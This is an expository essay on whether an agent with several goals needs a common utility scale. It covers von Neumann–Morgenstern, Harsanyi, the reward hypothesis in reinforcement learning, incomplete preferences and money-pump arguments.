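The hyperplane theorem concerns one choice at a time. An agent could choose Q today, as if its weights were equal, and P tomorrow, as if they were 0.9 and 0.1. The case for keeping the same scale from one choice to the next rests on a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It is about preferences between lotteries, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list its four axioms, which in plain words are:

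- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds one lottery at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, it finds the first at least as good as the third.
- Independence: if the agent prefers one lottery to another, it still does after the same chance of a third lottery is added to both.
- Continuity: if the agent ranks three lotteries as best, middle and worst, a high enough chance of the best (with the worst otherwise) is better than the middle one, and a low enough chance is worse.

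*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the independence axiom with food. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana is offered a choice of two coins. On heads, one yields an apple and the other a banana. On tails, both yield chocolate. The coins differ only on heads, so this person should prefer the one that can yield an apple.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if it ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. We can find the utilities by asking the agent about gambles. For example, we can assign ten hours on a project a utility of 1 and no hours a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between five hours for certain and a 70 per cent chance of ten hours (with nothing otherwise), five hours has a utility of 0.7. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, as with temperature scales, but once it is fixed, the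 agent's preferences determine every other utility.

The theorem allows an agent's preferences to reflect any number of concerns, provided that the agent can rank every pair of lotteries. Completeness is the most controversial part of this condition, since an agent may neither prefer one of two options nor regard them as equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same point about AI systems designed to pursue a single numerical reward, which leaves no room for goals that the agent cannot compare.

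### Wasted resources

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made a practical argument for the axioms. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that violating them wastes resources, so AI systems able to improve themselves would come to represent their goals as utility functions. He gave a short version in a talk the following year, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He imagined a machine that wants to play both chess and draughts, and so has to decide how much each game matters.

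His example of waste is a circular preference. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can keep driving between them, using up time and fuel, without ending up anywhere better by their own standards. An agent with several goals can develop circular preferences by following a procedure that looks reasonable. Suppose it has three goals that rank the cities as follows, and it settles each conflict by majority vote.

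| Goal | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Memphis | New York | Chicago |
| Friends | New York | Chicago | Memphis |
| Climate | Chicago | Memphis | New York |

Memphis beats New York on work and climate, New York beats Chicago on work and friends, and Chicago beats Memphis on friends and climate. Each goal's ranking is consistent, but a majority vote among the three goals produces a cycle. A weighted sum of scores cannot produce one, because it gives each city a single number and numbers can always be put in order.

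Omohundro thought that competition pushes agents towards consistency, because rivals profit from inconsistent ones, and that evolution does the same to animals. These pressures affect only the inconsistencies that someone is currently exploiting, whereas a machine examining its own design could look for all of them in advance. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of his argument, objects that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not imply that an AI system will become an expected-utility maximiser. Calculating the expected utility of every action takes too much computation, so real agents can be only approximately rational, as Omohundro accepted. An agent should fix an inconsistency when it expects to lose more by keeping it than by fixing it. This gives the traveller a good reason to stop driving in circles, but it is a weaker reason for an agent to rank every conceivable lottery.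 The driving example also concerns only transitivity, so the other axioms need separate arguments.

### Harsanyi's theorem

If an agent satisfies the axioms, it has a utility function, but nothing so far connects that function to the agent's separate goals. The economist John Harsanyi supplied a connection in 1955. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, was writing about people in a society, but the mathematics is the same for goals in an agent. With goals in place of people, the theorem has three premises:

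1. Each goal ranks lotteries in a way that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. This is automatic if the goal is a utility function and lotteries are compared by expected utility.
2. The agent's overall ranking of lotteries also satisfies the axioms.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for every goal, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for some goal, it is better overall. Philosophers call this ex-ante Pareto, because it compares lotteries before anyone knows how they turn out.

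The overall utility is therefore a weighted sum of the goals' utilities, with positive weights. Harsanyi's theorem gives one set of weights for all the agent's comparisons, whereas the hyperplane theorem allows different weights for different efficient choices.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem by dividing fruit between two people, and their proof carries over to two goals. Let each goal's utility run from 0 to 1, and let V(a, b) be the overall utility of an outcome that scores a on one goal and b on the other, with V(0, 0) = 0. Compare two coin tosses. One gives (a, b) or (0, 0), and the other gives (a, 0) or (0, b). Both have expected scores of a/2 and b/2, so by ex-ante Pareto they are equally good overall:

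½V(a, b) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, b).

Now compare (a, 0) for certain with a lottery that gives (1, 0) with probability a and (0, 0) otherwise. These also have the same expected scores on both goals, so V(a, 0) = a · V(1, 0). In the same way, V(0, b) = b · V(0, 1). Substituting these into the equation and doubling both sides gives

V(a, b) = a · V(1, 0) + b · V(0, 1).

The weights are V(1, 0) and V(0, 1), the overall utilities of fully achieving one goal and achieving none of the other. This version of the proof uses outcomes such as (a, 0) that may not exist in a particular problem, but the theorem also holds without them.

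The coin tosses show that ex-ante Pareto is a strong assumption. It implies that whether the goals succeed together or separately makes no difference, as long as each has the same chance of success. Yet someone who posts two copies of an urgent letter would much rather be sure that exactly one arrives than toss a coin between both and neither, even if each copy's chance of arriving is the same. This is because the second copy adds nothing once the first has arrived, so the sender's real goal is that at least one arrives. Harsanyi's theorem applies only once the agent's list of goals leaves nothing out.

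The premises need not hold exactly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that the overall utility stays close to a weighted sum under small violations of the Pareto condition. The result also has versions for incomplete preferences, including one in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026).

### A compromise that no weighted sum selects

Suppose an agent must choose between three outcomes that score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on its two goals. Many people would choose (4, 4), but no weighted sum ranks it first. If the weights add up to 1, (4, 4) always scores 4. The better of the two extremes always scores at least 5, because at least one of the weights is a half or more.

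Adding the square roots of the scores does select the compromise, which totals 2 + 2 = 4, while either extreme totals about 3.16. This is still a common scale, since it gives every outcome one number, but each further point on a goal adds less than the last.

A coin toss between the extremes has expected scores of (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both goals. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) points out that, in general, such mixtures can beat a compromise that falls below the line joining the extremes. That is why the hyperplane theorem assumes mixing by chance. Once the coin toss is available, (4, 4) is no longer Pareto-efficient in expected scores, so the theorem no longer implies that some weights make it optimal. But (5, 5) is only an average, and each toss gives one goal 10 and the other 0.

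Whether the toss is better than the compromise depends on how the agent combines chance with the two goals. Here are three rules:

| Rule | Either extreme | (4, 4) | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores, then average over the toss | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Add the square roots, then average over the toss | 3.16 | 4 | 3.16 |
| Average each score over the toss, then add the square roots | 3.16 | 4 | 4.47 |

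An agent that adds scores satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises. It is indifferent between the toss and the extremes, and prefers all of them to the compromise.

An agent that adds the square roots of the scores before averaging prefers a certain (4, 4) to the toss. It satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, because it ranks lotteries by the expected value of one function. It rejects ex-ante Pareto, because it ranks the toss lower even though the toss has a higher expected score on both goals. It still satisfies the Pareto condition for certain outcomes, because a higher score on either goal always raises the total. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention several philosophers who take this position about people, often because they care about how equally people end up.

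An agent that averages before taking square roots prefers the toss to everything else. This preference satisfies ex-ante Pareto but violates independence, because the agent ranks (10, 0) and (0, 10) equally and independence implies that a toss between them is no better than either. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk trace objections to independence in Harsanyi's argument to a 1967 paper by the economist Peter Diamond. Although one might defend the preference on the grounds that the toss gives both goals a fair chance, the agent will regret the toss as soon as the coin lands, because it ranks (4, 4) above either extreme. If it can still switch to (4, 4), it will, and it will end up with a compromise it could have chosen without the toss.

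One can prefer (4, 4) without rejecting any premise if the scores are not the goals' von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. If each goal is to have enough of something, such as food or water, ten units may be much less than twice as good as five. Suppose each goal's utility is the square root of its score. The toss then gives each goal an expected utility of about 1.58, while the compromise gives each a utility of 2. The compromise is now better for both goals, and the sum of the square roots is an instance of Harsanyi's weighted sum.

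Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected to this choice of scale, arguing that Harsanyi's utilities, which come from attitudes to gambles, may not measure how well off people are. The philosopher Hilary Greaves replies in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that words like "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory, so the dispute is largely about words. The practical lesson for an agent with several goals is to check what its scores measure before adding them up, since hours, money and kilometres are rarely utilities.

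The compromise can also lose its appeal when the choice repeats. If the same choice comes up twice and only the totals matter, the agent can take (10, 0) and then (0, 10), which gives (10, 10) without gambling. Choosing the compromise twice gives only (8, 8). This does not work for a goal that must be served every time, such as eating every day.

### Single rewards for learning agents

Researchers have a similar dispute in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much as possible of a numerical signal called reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of one such signal. Bowling and colleagues work out exactly what must be true of an agent's preferences for the hypothesis to hold, without confirming or refuting it.

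The argument begins with preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are histories, meaning finite sequences of observations and actions. If the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, every history has a utility, and the reward for a step can be the change it makes to the utility of the history so far. However, this reward may depend on the entire past, which the agent would have to remember.

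For a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Take two histories and put the same step t in front of both. According to the axiom, this multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a reward r and a discount factor γ such that

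u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h),

where t·h is the history h with the step t in front. Someone who wants to drink tea on one day and coffee on the other violates the fifth axiom. Tea on the first day makes coffee better on the second, and coffee on the first day makes tea better, so the first step reverses the preference instead of scaling it. Including yesterday's drink in what the agent observes today solves the problem.

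Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove an analogue of Harsanyi's theorem for agents with several rewards. Suppose a rule ranks all policies by their expected totals on each reward. If a single reward function reproduces the whole ranking, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too. Many natural rules are not weighted sums, such as ranking policies by their lowest total, counting how many totals reach a threshold, or using one reward only to break ties on another. Apart from degenerate cases, no single reward function can reproduce these rules.

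The rule about worst scores shows what goes wrong. Suppose each action earns a point on one of two goals. To raise the lower total, the agent needs to know which goal has fewer points, and that depends on what it has already done. But a single reward that depends only on the current state and action always has an optimal policy that ignores the past.

Skalse and Abate's theorem concerns the ranking of all policies, not only which one is best. They require this because learning agents in complicated environments seldom find the best policy, so the reward must also rank mediocre ones correctly. They also prove that, for any nontrivial reward function, no other reward function gives every history the square root of its total under the first, if each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor of at least 0.5. An agent whose utility function takes square roots of totals can therefore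 have a common scale that no step-by-step reward expresses.

In *Reward is enough*, David Silver, Sutton and two colleagues argued that maximising reward could account for all of intelligence, and that one reward can represent weighted combinations of goals. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) disagree in *Scalar reward is not enough*. Their mathematical objections are that weighted sums cannot select compromises like (4, 4), and that no single number can represent a strict priority, where the smallest gain on one goal outweighs any gain on another. Their practical objection is that an agent with only total scores for its policies, say 10 for P and 14 for Q, can't tell which is better if the second goal stops mattering. An agent that has recorded the separate scores, (10, 0) for P and (8, 6) for Q, can switch to P immediately.

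Bowling and colleagues reply that using several rewards lets an agent express more preferences, but the added ones all violate at least one of their axioms. A strict priority violates continuity, because the agent won't accept even a tiny chance of losing on the important goal for a gain on the other. Constraints can violate independence. Suppose a taxi firm wants to earn as much as possible while keeping its average punctuality score at 0 or above. It can choose plan X, which earns 5 and scores −1 for punctuality, or plan Y, which earns 3 and scores 0. It chooses Y, because X breaks the constraint. Now mix each plan equally with plan Z, which earns nothing and scores 2. Both mixtures meet the constraint, so the firm now prefers the one with X, which earns 2.5, to the one with Y, which earns 1.5.

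This reply works only for someone who accepts the axioms, and the taxi firm may reasonably care more about its constraint than about independence. But the (4, 4) example is an objection to weighted sums, not to common scales, because adding square roots handles it without violating any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The critics' own design also uses a common scale. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley give the agent a separate reward for each goal and a utility function that combines them. They acknowledge that this still turns several numbers into one, but inside the agent instead of beforehand. The separate scores therefore remain available when priorities change, and the agent can average each score before combining them, as in the last row of the table above. Much of the disagreement is about when to combine the goals and how much information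 to keep, so it is smaller than it sounds in their report that Sutton told them in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

### Where the weights come from

Harsanyi's theorem shows that weights exist, but not what they are. A weight is meaningful only relative to the units in which its goal is measured. If an agent starts measuring project A in minutes instead of hours, its scores on A become 60 times larger, and it must divide A's weight by 60 to keep making the same choices. Giving every goal equal weight is therefore not a neutral starting point, because the resulting choices depend on the units.

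A common remedy is to rescale each goal so that its worst available score is 0 and its best is 1. The ranking then depends on which options are available. With P, Q and R from the earlier example, the rescaled scores add up to 1 for P (10, 0), 1.4 for Q (8, 6) and 1 for R (0, 10). Suppose a new policy scoring (40, 0) becomes available. Dividing the first score by 40 instead of 10 reduces Q's total to 0.8, below R's total of 1, although neither policy has changed.

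There are moral reasons to look for equal weights when combining the preferences of different people. Harsanyi imagined someone choosing a society with an equal chance of becoming each of its members. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) derives equal weights by adding a further condition to his premises. Harsanyi's thought experiment doesn't carry over to one person's goals, because a person can't become one of their goals, and there is no similar reason to give a hobby the same weight as a child's health.

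One can also try to infer an agent's weights from its choices. If it chooses Q over P and R, and its weights add up to 1, the weight on the first goal must lie between a third and three quarters. Further choices narrow the range. This can help someone who is sure about some trade-offs and wants to settle others consistently with them. It does not help an agent that has no idea how to compare its goals, because the theorems derive the weights from a ranking of lotteries that the agent must already have.

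They also do not show that the agent uses the weights to decide. A person might divide their time between work and family by habit, without ever comparing the two in numbers, and still make exactly the choices that maximise a weighted sum.

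## The case for several goals without a common scale

The theorems behind the common scale assume completeness, which many philosophers and some economists reject. They hold that an agent can have no rate of exchange between two of its goals and still choose rationally when the goals conflict. Such an agent has incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one to the other nor considers them equally good.

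Philosophers often call the goals in these cases incommensurable, a word with several meanings. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, recommends keeping it for values that no common unit can measure. The lack of a unit does not rule out comparison, because one can rank options without measuring the distances between them. In Chang's terms, two options are incomparable only if no positive comparison, such as "better" or "equally good", holds between them. The dispute about a common scale is mainly about whether an agent's ranking may leave some options incomparable.

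### The small-improvement argument

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between two successful careers, one as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Suppose this person prefers neither. One might infer that they find the careers equally good, but then the slightest improvement to either career should settle the choice. Someone indifferent between two ten-pound notes will take whichever comes with an extra penny. The person choosing a career may well have no preference even after the law firm raises its offer a little. The argument has four steps:

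1. The person prefers neither law nor music.
2. They prefer law with slightly better pay to law.
3. They do not prefer law with slightly better pay to music.
4. If they were indifferent between law and music, step 2 would commit them to preferring the better-paid law career to music, which step 3 denies. So they are not indifferent, and the two careers are unranked.

Chang named this the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces a version about preferences to the 1950s, when the mathematician Duncan Luce credited it to Howard Raiffa.

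Not knowing which career is better could explain the case only if the person didn't know their own preferences. Uncertainty about how the careers would go is not enough, because someone who maximises expected utility still gives each uncertain career an expected utility, and if these were equal, the higher salary would break the tie.

Another objection is that the comparison is vague. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and it may likewise be indeterminate whether law is at least as good as music. Gustafsson (2013), in *Indeterminacy and the Small-Improvement Argument*, concludes that the argument fails for this reason. If so, one of the usual relations may hold between the careers, although there is no fact about which. This is a serious objection to the claim that the careers are incomparable, but it matters less to the person choosing, who still has to pick a career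 without an exchange rate.

Step 4 also relies on transitivity. A defender of completeness could say that the person is indifferent between music and each law career but prefers one law career to the other. That keeps preferences complete but violates transitivity, which is another of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so it doesn't help the case for a common scale. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) treats the small-improvement argument as one of three related arguments and derives the exact conditions under which they reveal incomplete preferences. It adds that these arguments need not threaten rational choice, and arguably do so only if preferences are complete.

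Chang accepts the argument but thinks it overlooks a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and they worked in such different fields that "equally creative" seems wrong too. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, running from Michelangelo down to one who is plainly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. She holds that one small step cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must also be comparable with Michelangelo. Critics object that this reasoning resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else.

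Under all these views, an agent's preferences may leave some pairs of options unranked. The small-improvement argument makes it very plausible that people have such gaps in their preferences, but it does not show that a rational agent should tolerate them.

### Choosing from an incomplete ranking

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished a best option, which is at least as good as every alternative, from a maximal option, which no alternative beats. The two coincide when preferences are complete, but when preferences are incomplete there may be several maximal options and no best one.

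Suppose the person choosing a career cares about pay and fulfilment, and thinks pay deserves between 40 and 60 per cent of the weight but can't be more precise. They prefer one career to another if it has the higher weighted sum for every weight in that range. Checking the sums at 40 and 60 per cent is enough.

| Career | Pay | Fulfilment | Sum if pay has 40% | Sum if pay has 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
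| Music | 3 | 8 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Law | 8 | 3 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Law, better paid | 9 | 3 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Law, much better paid | 11 | 3 | 6.2 | 7.8 |

The person prefers the better-paid law career to the ordinary one but ranks neither against music, as in Raz's example. If the first three careers are available, none is best, and only music and the better-paid law career are maximal. If the firm offers a salary worth 11, law beats music at every weight, so a large enough improvement makes the two careers comparable.

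If an agent accepted every set of positive weights on its goals, its maximal options would be the Pareto-efficient ones. Incomplete preferences therefore cover the range between Pareto efficiency, which settles very few conflicts between goals, and a common scale, which settles them all.

According to Sen, choosing a maximal option is rational. If there are finitely many options and the agent's preferences do not run in a circle, at least one option is maximal, so the agent always has a rational choice. Chang disagrees, because she holds that a choice needs the support of a positive comparison and that nothing could justify taking one of two truly incomparable options over the other. Sen's position seems stronger. A hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water still has good reason to take one of them, since both are better than starving.

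In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann showed how much of utility theory survives without completeness. If an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy the other axioms, with a suitable version of continuity, there is a utility function u such that

if the agent prefers X to Y, then u(X) > u(Y),

where u(X) is the expected utility of lottery X. The implication runs only one way, so a higher utility does not show that the agent has a preference. In the career example, giving pay and fulfilment equal weight yields 5.5 for music, 5.5 for law and 6 for the better-paid law career. This respects the person's one preference among the three, for better-paid over ordinary law, but also puts better-paid law above music, which the person does not.

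Maximising Aumann's function always gives a maximal option, because anything the agent preferred would have a higher utility. The agent can therefore use a common scale to choose, even though the scale does not express its preferences. Many other functions would work just as well, such as one that gives pay 45 per cent of the weight. To represent the gaps as well as the preferences, one needs a set of functions, and the agent prefers X to Y when they all give X a higher utility. Nau, in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, works out the form of such sets for agents who are also unsure of the probabilities.

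The philosopher Isaac Levi, in *Hard Choices* (1986), proposed a stricter rule than Sen's for acting while a conflict is unresolved. The agent keeps every ranking that it has not ruled out, together with the weighted mixtures of them, and considers only options that are best on at least one. If several remain, it can choose among them on other grounds, such as avoiding the worst possible result, without treating the conflict as resolved. With the outcomes (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) from the previous section and no weights ruled out, Sen's rule allows the compromise (4, 4) because it is maximal, but Levi's excludes it because no weighted sum ranks it first. Levi's rule allows only options that are best on some acceptable common scale, while Sen's can also allow others.

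Choosing is also harder when outcomes depend on chance. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) consider someone who has no preference between becoming a lawyer and becoming a poet, even if one career pays a dollar more. This person must choose between two gambles on a fair coin.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Lawyer | Poet |
| Sweetened | Poet and $1 | Lawyer and $1 |

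The sweetened gamble offers the same chance of each career, with a dollar added. However the coin lands, the two gambles lead to different careers, so the person will not prefer the sweetened result to the plain one. Francis and Gustafsson argue that the person should still prefer the sweetened gamble, because it offers the same prospects of fulfilment and more money. An agent with a range of weights would also prefer it, because it has the higher expected sum at every weight. Philosophers remain divided about such cases, but their answer lets an agent rank many gambles whose outcomes it can't rank. Francis and Gustafsson do not endorse incomplete preferences, and think it far from clear that rationality permits them.

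### Strict priorities

An agent can also rank every pair of options without an exchange rate between its goals, if it puts one goal first and uses the second only to break ties. An option that scores 5 on the first goal and 0 on the second then beats one that scores 4 and 1,000. This ranking is complete and transitive, so the small-improvement argument does not apply. It violates only continuity (see the previous section).

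Strict priority is simple, but few people could live by it. Chang gives the example of an emergency doctor who could save lives for 20 hours a day instead of 16. If saving lives had strict priority over good food, the doctor could never stop for a proper meal. Almost any action also slightly changes the probability of somebody's death, so the second goal would hardly ever affect a decision. A more moderate version gives a goal priority only up to a threshold. Moderate forms of deontology, the view that some duties hold whatever the benefits of breaking them, work like this. On such a view, one should not lie to increase overall welfare unless the gain is as great as preventing a nuclear war.

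Everyday priorities usually have thresholds too. *Strength And Order In Practical Reasoning* (2002) draws on Raz's idea of an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Someone who has promised to spend the weekend at the beach with their family does not weigh the promise against a trip to Paris to buy paintings, because the promise rules the trip out. But the paper allows that breaking the promise could be justified if the paintings became very cheap, which would mean that their price was relevant from the start.

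### Trade-offs that change with the situation

Another objection to a common scale is that it explains nothing. In *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals*, Edmonds uses chess as an example. A player in the opening cannot calculate which moves lead to a win, so they rely on rough indicators such as the number of pieces, the advance of the pawns, control of the central squares and the time left on the clock. How much of one indicator the player will give up for another depends on the position and the opponent, and may differ between two games even when both are the same. Edmonds infers that the trade-off results from the player's decision and does not motivate it. He suggests that firms are in much the same position, as they want to survive and guide their decisions by profit, steady cash flow, customer loyalty and the range of their products.

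Most of this is compatible with a common scale. A player who values a knight more in closed positions than in open ones can be maximising one function, as long as the function takes the position into account. All the indicators also serve the single goal of winning, so a player could in principle combine them into one estimate of the chance of winning. A player who trades off the indicators differently in identical circumstances is harder to reconcile with a common scale, because no function of the circumstances can reproduce those choices, though such a player may just be inconsistent.

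Edmonds has a better point about evidence, which is that a utility function inferred from a choice can't also explain that choice. The function is useful only if it predicts what the agent does elsewhere, and one that needs revising for every new situation predicts nothing. This answers the objection that an agent's choices reveal its utility function, whatever it was thinking. It counts against assuming that every agent has a common scale, but it doesn't show that agents are better off without one.

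### Conflicting principles about populations

Several theorems in population ethics, which compares outcomes containing different numbers of people, show that no complete ranking of outcomes can satisfy all the principles that people find compelling. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, uses them to argue that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have utility functions. One of the theorems, due to the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, can be explained in a few steps, using numbers chosen only for illustration.

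1. Start with a million people who all have excellent lives, at a welfare level of 100.
2. Raise them all to 101 and add 100 million people at level 1, whose lives are just worth living. Everyone already there gains and the new lives are good, so the result is no worse.
3. Bring everybody to level 2. This removes the inequality and raises total welfare from 201 million to 202 million, so again the result is no worse.
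4. Raise everybody to level 3, which is plainly better.
5. By now the excellent lives have disappeared. Many people hold that some population of excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living. If the first population is one of these, it is at least as good as the last.

Under steps 2 to 4, the last population is better than the first, but under step 5, the first is at least as good as the last. No transitive ranking can accept all four comparisons.

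Eckersley proposes leaving some of the four comparisons open. He proves that at least two must stay open, because any three together settle the fourth. He also considers an agent that assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four comparisons, so the probabilities of violating each one add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is a quarter or more. For a cycle of n comparisons, at least one is 1/n or more.

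These results show how much uncertainty the proposal needs, but they do not remove the conflict. An agent that leaves two comparisons open avoids contradicting the principles behind them, but it does not follow them either, since each requires a definite ranking. One could instead reject one of the principles, as some philosophers do when they accept that step 4's crowded world is better. The version with probabilities also fits the idea that there is one correct ranking which nobody yet knows. Uncertainty about what that common scale is gives no reason to do without one, so only the version with unranked pairs supports incomplete preferences. Eckersley lists several ways for an agent with such preferences to act when torn, including doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and looking for a clearly better option, and calls none of them ideal.

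### The money pump

The main objection to incomplete preferences is that they can lead an agent to throw away something it values. Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A but doesn't rank B against either. In the career example, A+ is the better-paid law career, A is the ordinary one and B is music. The agent has A+ and receives an offer to swap it for B. Since it doesn't prefer A+ to B, it may accept. It then receives an offer to swap B for A, and may accept that too. It has moved from A+ to A, which it likes less, though its preferences ruled out neither swap. If it then pays to get A+ back, the process can begin again. Philosophers call this a money pump.

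*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) distinguishes forcing money pumps, in which an agent's preferences require it to accept a loss, from non-forcing ones, in which they only allow it. Omohundro's traveller, who drives in circles between three cities, is caught in a forcing pump because circular preferences require every move. The agent with A+, A and B faces a non-forcing pump, since it may lose but can also decline either swap. An agent whose preferences contain no cycles is safe from forcing pumps when it knows what each option leads to, even if it never looks ahead.

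Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) is the fullest recent defence of these arguments. It presents what he considers compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, and one for continuity that he considers almost compelling. He had argued earlier, in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, that the money pump for transitivity fails if rationality permits incomplete preferences. Cyclic preferences can still be money-pumped, but transitivity requires more than the absence of cycles.

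The money pump for completeness also needs more support than the one against cycles, as Francis and Gustafsson acknowledge. Gustafsson adds a principle of precaution to turn a possible loss into an unavoidable one. Roughly, an agent should avoid a situation where it might choose something worse and could not gain anything, even if the choice would be entirely its own. This is hard to accept, because an agent that can rely on itself to decline the bad swap has no reason to avoid the offer.

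In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objects more generally to the claim that theorems prove an agent will waste resources unless it maximises expected utility. People who expect advanced AI systems to maximise expected utility often make this claim. Thornley argues that money-pump arguments are not theorems, because their conclusions depend on substantive assumptions, and that an assumption crucial to the argument for completeness is probably false. The agent can adopt a policy of never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up A+ for B, it refuses A. It ends with either A+ or B, and it considers neither worse than the other.

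Petersen develops this policy into a general rule. At each point the agent discards any plan still open to it that it likes less than another open plan. If several remain, it also discards those that are worse than a plan it could have followed earlier. Petersen proves that, under certainty, an agent that follows the rule never ends up with an outcome worse than another it could have reached from the start. Petersen also extends the result to uncertain outcomes, including cases where the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

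The simple money pump therefore fails to show that every rational agent must have complete preferences. It does show that an agent with incomplete preferences needs some way to coordinate its choices over time, because an agent that treats each offer as if it were the first can lose repeatedly.

### Dependence on the past

The reply makes choice depend on history. Suppose two agents with the same preferences must each choose between A and B. The one that has just given up A+ must take B, but the one that was never offered A+ may take either. Their future prospects are identical, and on a common view of rationality nothing else should matter. Neither agent can now get A+, so letting it influence the choice looks like the sunk cost fallacy.

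The comparison with the film is not quite fair, because someone who stays in the cinema does something they would rather not do, and Petersen's rule never requires that. The rule uses the past only to narrow the options that the agent's present preferences leave open. Resolute choice, another way of avoiding money pumps, is more demanding, since a resolute agent keeps to its original plan even when it would now prefer to abandon it. Gustafsson spends a chapter arguing against resolute choice, but objections to acting against one's present preferences do not apply to an agent that looks back only to break deadlocks.

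Another kind of reply is that the options themselves give reasons to stick with a choice. Nien-hê Hsieh, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, points out that constantly switching careers is close to having none, so the reasons for choosing law or music are also reasons against switching back and forth. Someone who has chosen music may also come to value it more. Chang thinks that when an agent's existing reasons run out, it can create a new reason to stick with one option by committing to it. These replies apply better to careers and marriages than to quick exchanges of goods, where commitment adds no value.

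John Broome's answer applies more widely. Someone who chooses law over music also chooses it over every worse career in music. If they later accept one of those worse careers, they end up worse off than they might have been, but they are not irrational if they have changed their mind and now disown the earlier choice. It would be puzzling only if they endorsed both choices at once.

Besides history, the way unranked options are described can settle a choice between them. *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects* (2022) suggests that this can be rational when preferences are incomplete. If an agent's preferences leave two options open, something else has to decide between them, such as a description, a coin toss or the memory of an earlier choice. Critics will see dependence on descriptions as a further drawback of incomplete preferences, but this reply answers them. Dependence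 on the past is a real but mild departure from the standard theory, and here the defenders of incomplete preferences have the stronger argument.

### Whether the rule completes the preferences

The other reply is harder to answer. An agent that swaps A+ for B and then refuses A behaves like one with complete preferences that ranks B at least as high as A+, and A+ above A. The same is true of any series of choices that the agent can foresee and whose results are certain. If the agent ends with an option that no other beats, some complete ranking consistent with its preferences puts that option first. One might therefore say that the rule avoids the pump by implicitly supplying the missing preferences.

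Petersen replies that what an agent does is different from what its preferences require. The mule that cannot rank hay against water picks one arbitrarily. Once it is walking towards the hay, anyone can predict that it will eat hay, but it could just as rationally have gone to the water. Edmonds's point about evidence supports this reply, since a ranking that puts hay first fits what the mule did but gives no evidence of which way it will go tomorrow.

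Two separate decisions can distinguish an agent with incomplete preferences from one with a complete ranking. Suppose an agent takes B when offered A+ or B, and on another occasion takes A when offered A or B. No fixed, complete ranking that puts A+ above A allows both choices. The first requires B to rank at least as high as A+, and therefore above A, which rules out the second. An agent with incomplete preferences can make both choices if its rule treats them as separate problems.

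If the agent treats its whole life as one long problem, each option it turns down can limit what it may choose later, and it may gradually come to rank options it had left unranked. Petersen calls this worry trammelling and proves some limits on it for an agent that keeps discovering choices it had not foreseen. If those choices bring no new outcomes, the agent can still end with any of its original maximal outcomes. If they do bring new outcomes, some of the gaps in its preferences can close, but an agent with transitive preferences remains free to choose between unranked options that nothing else beats.

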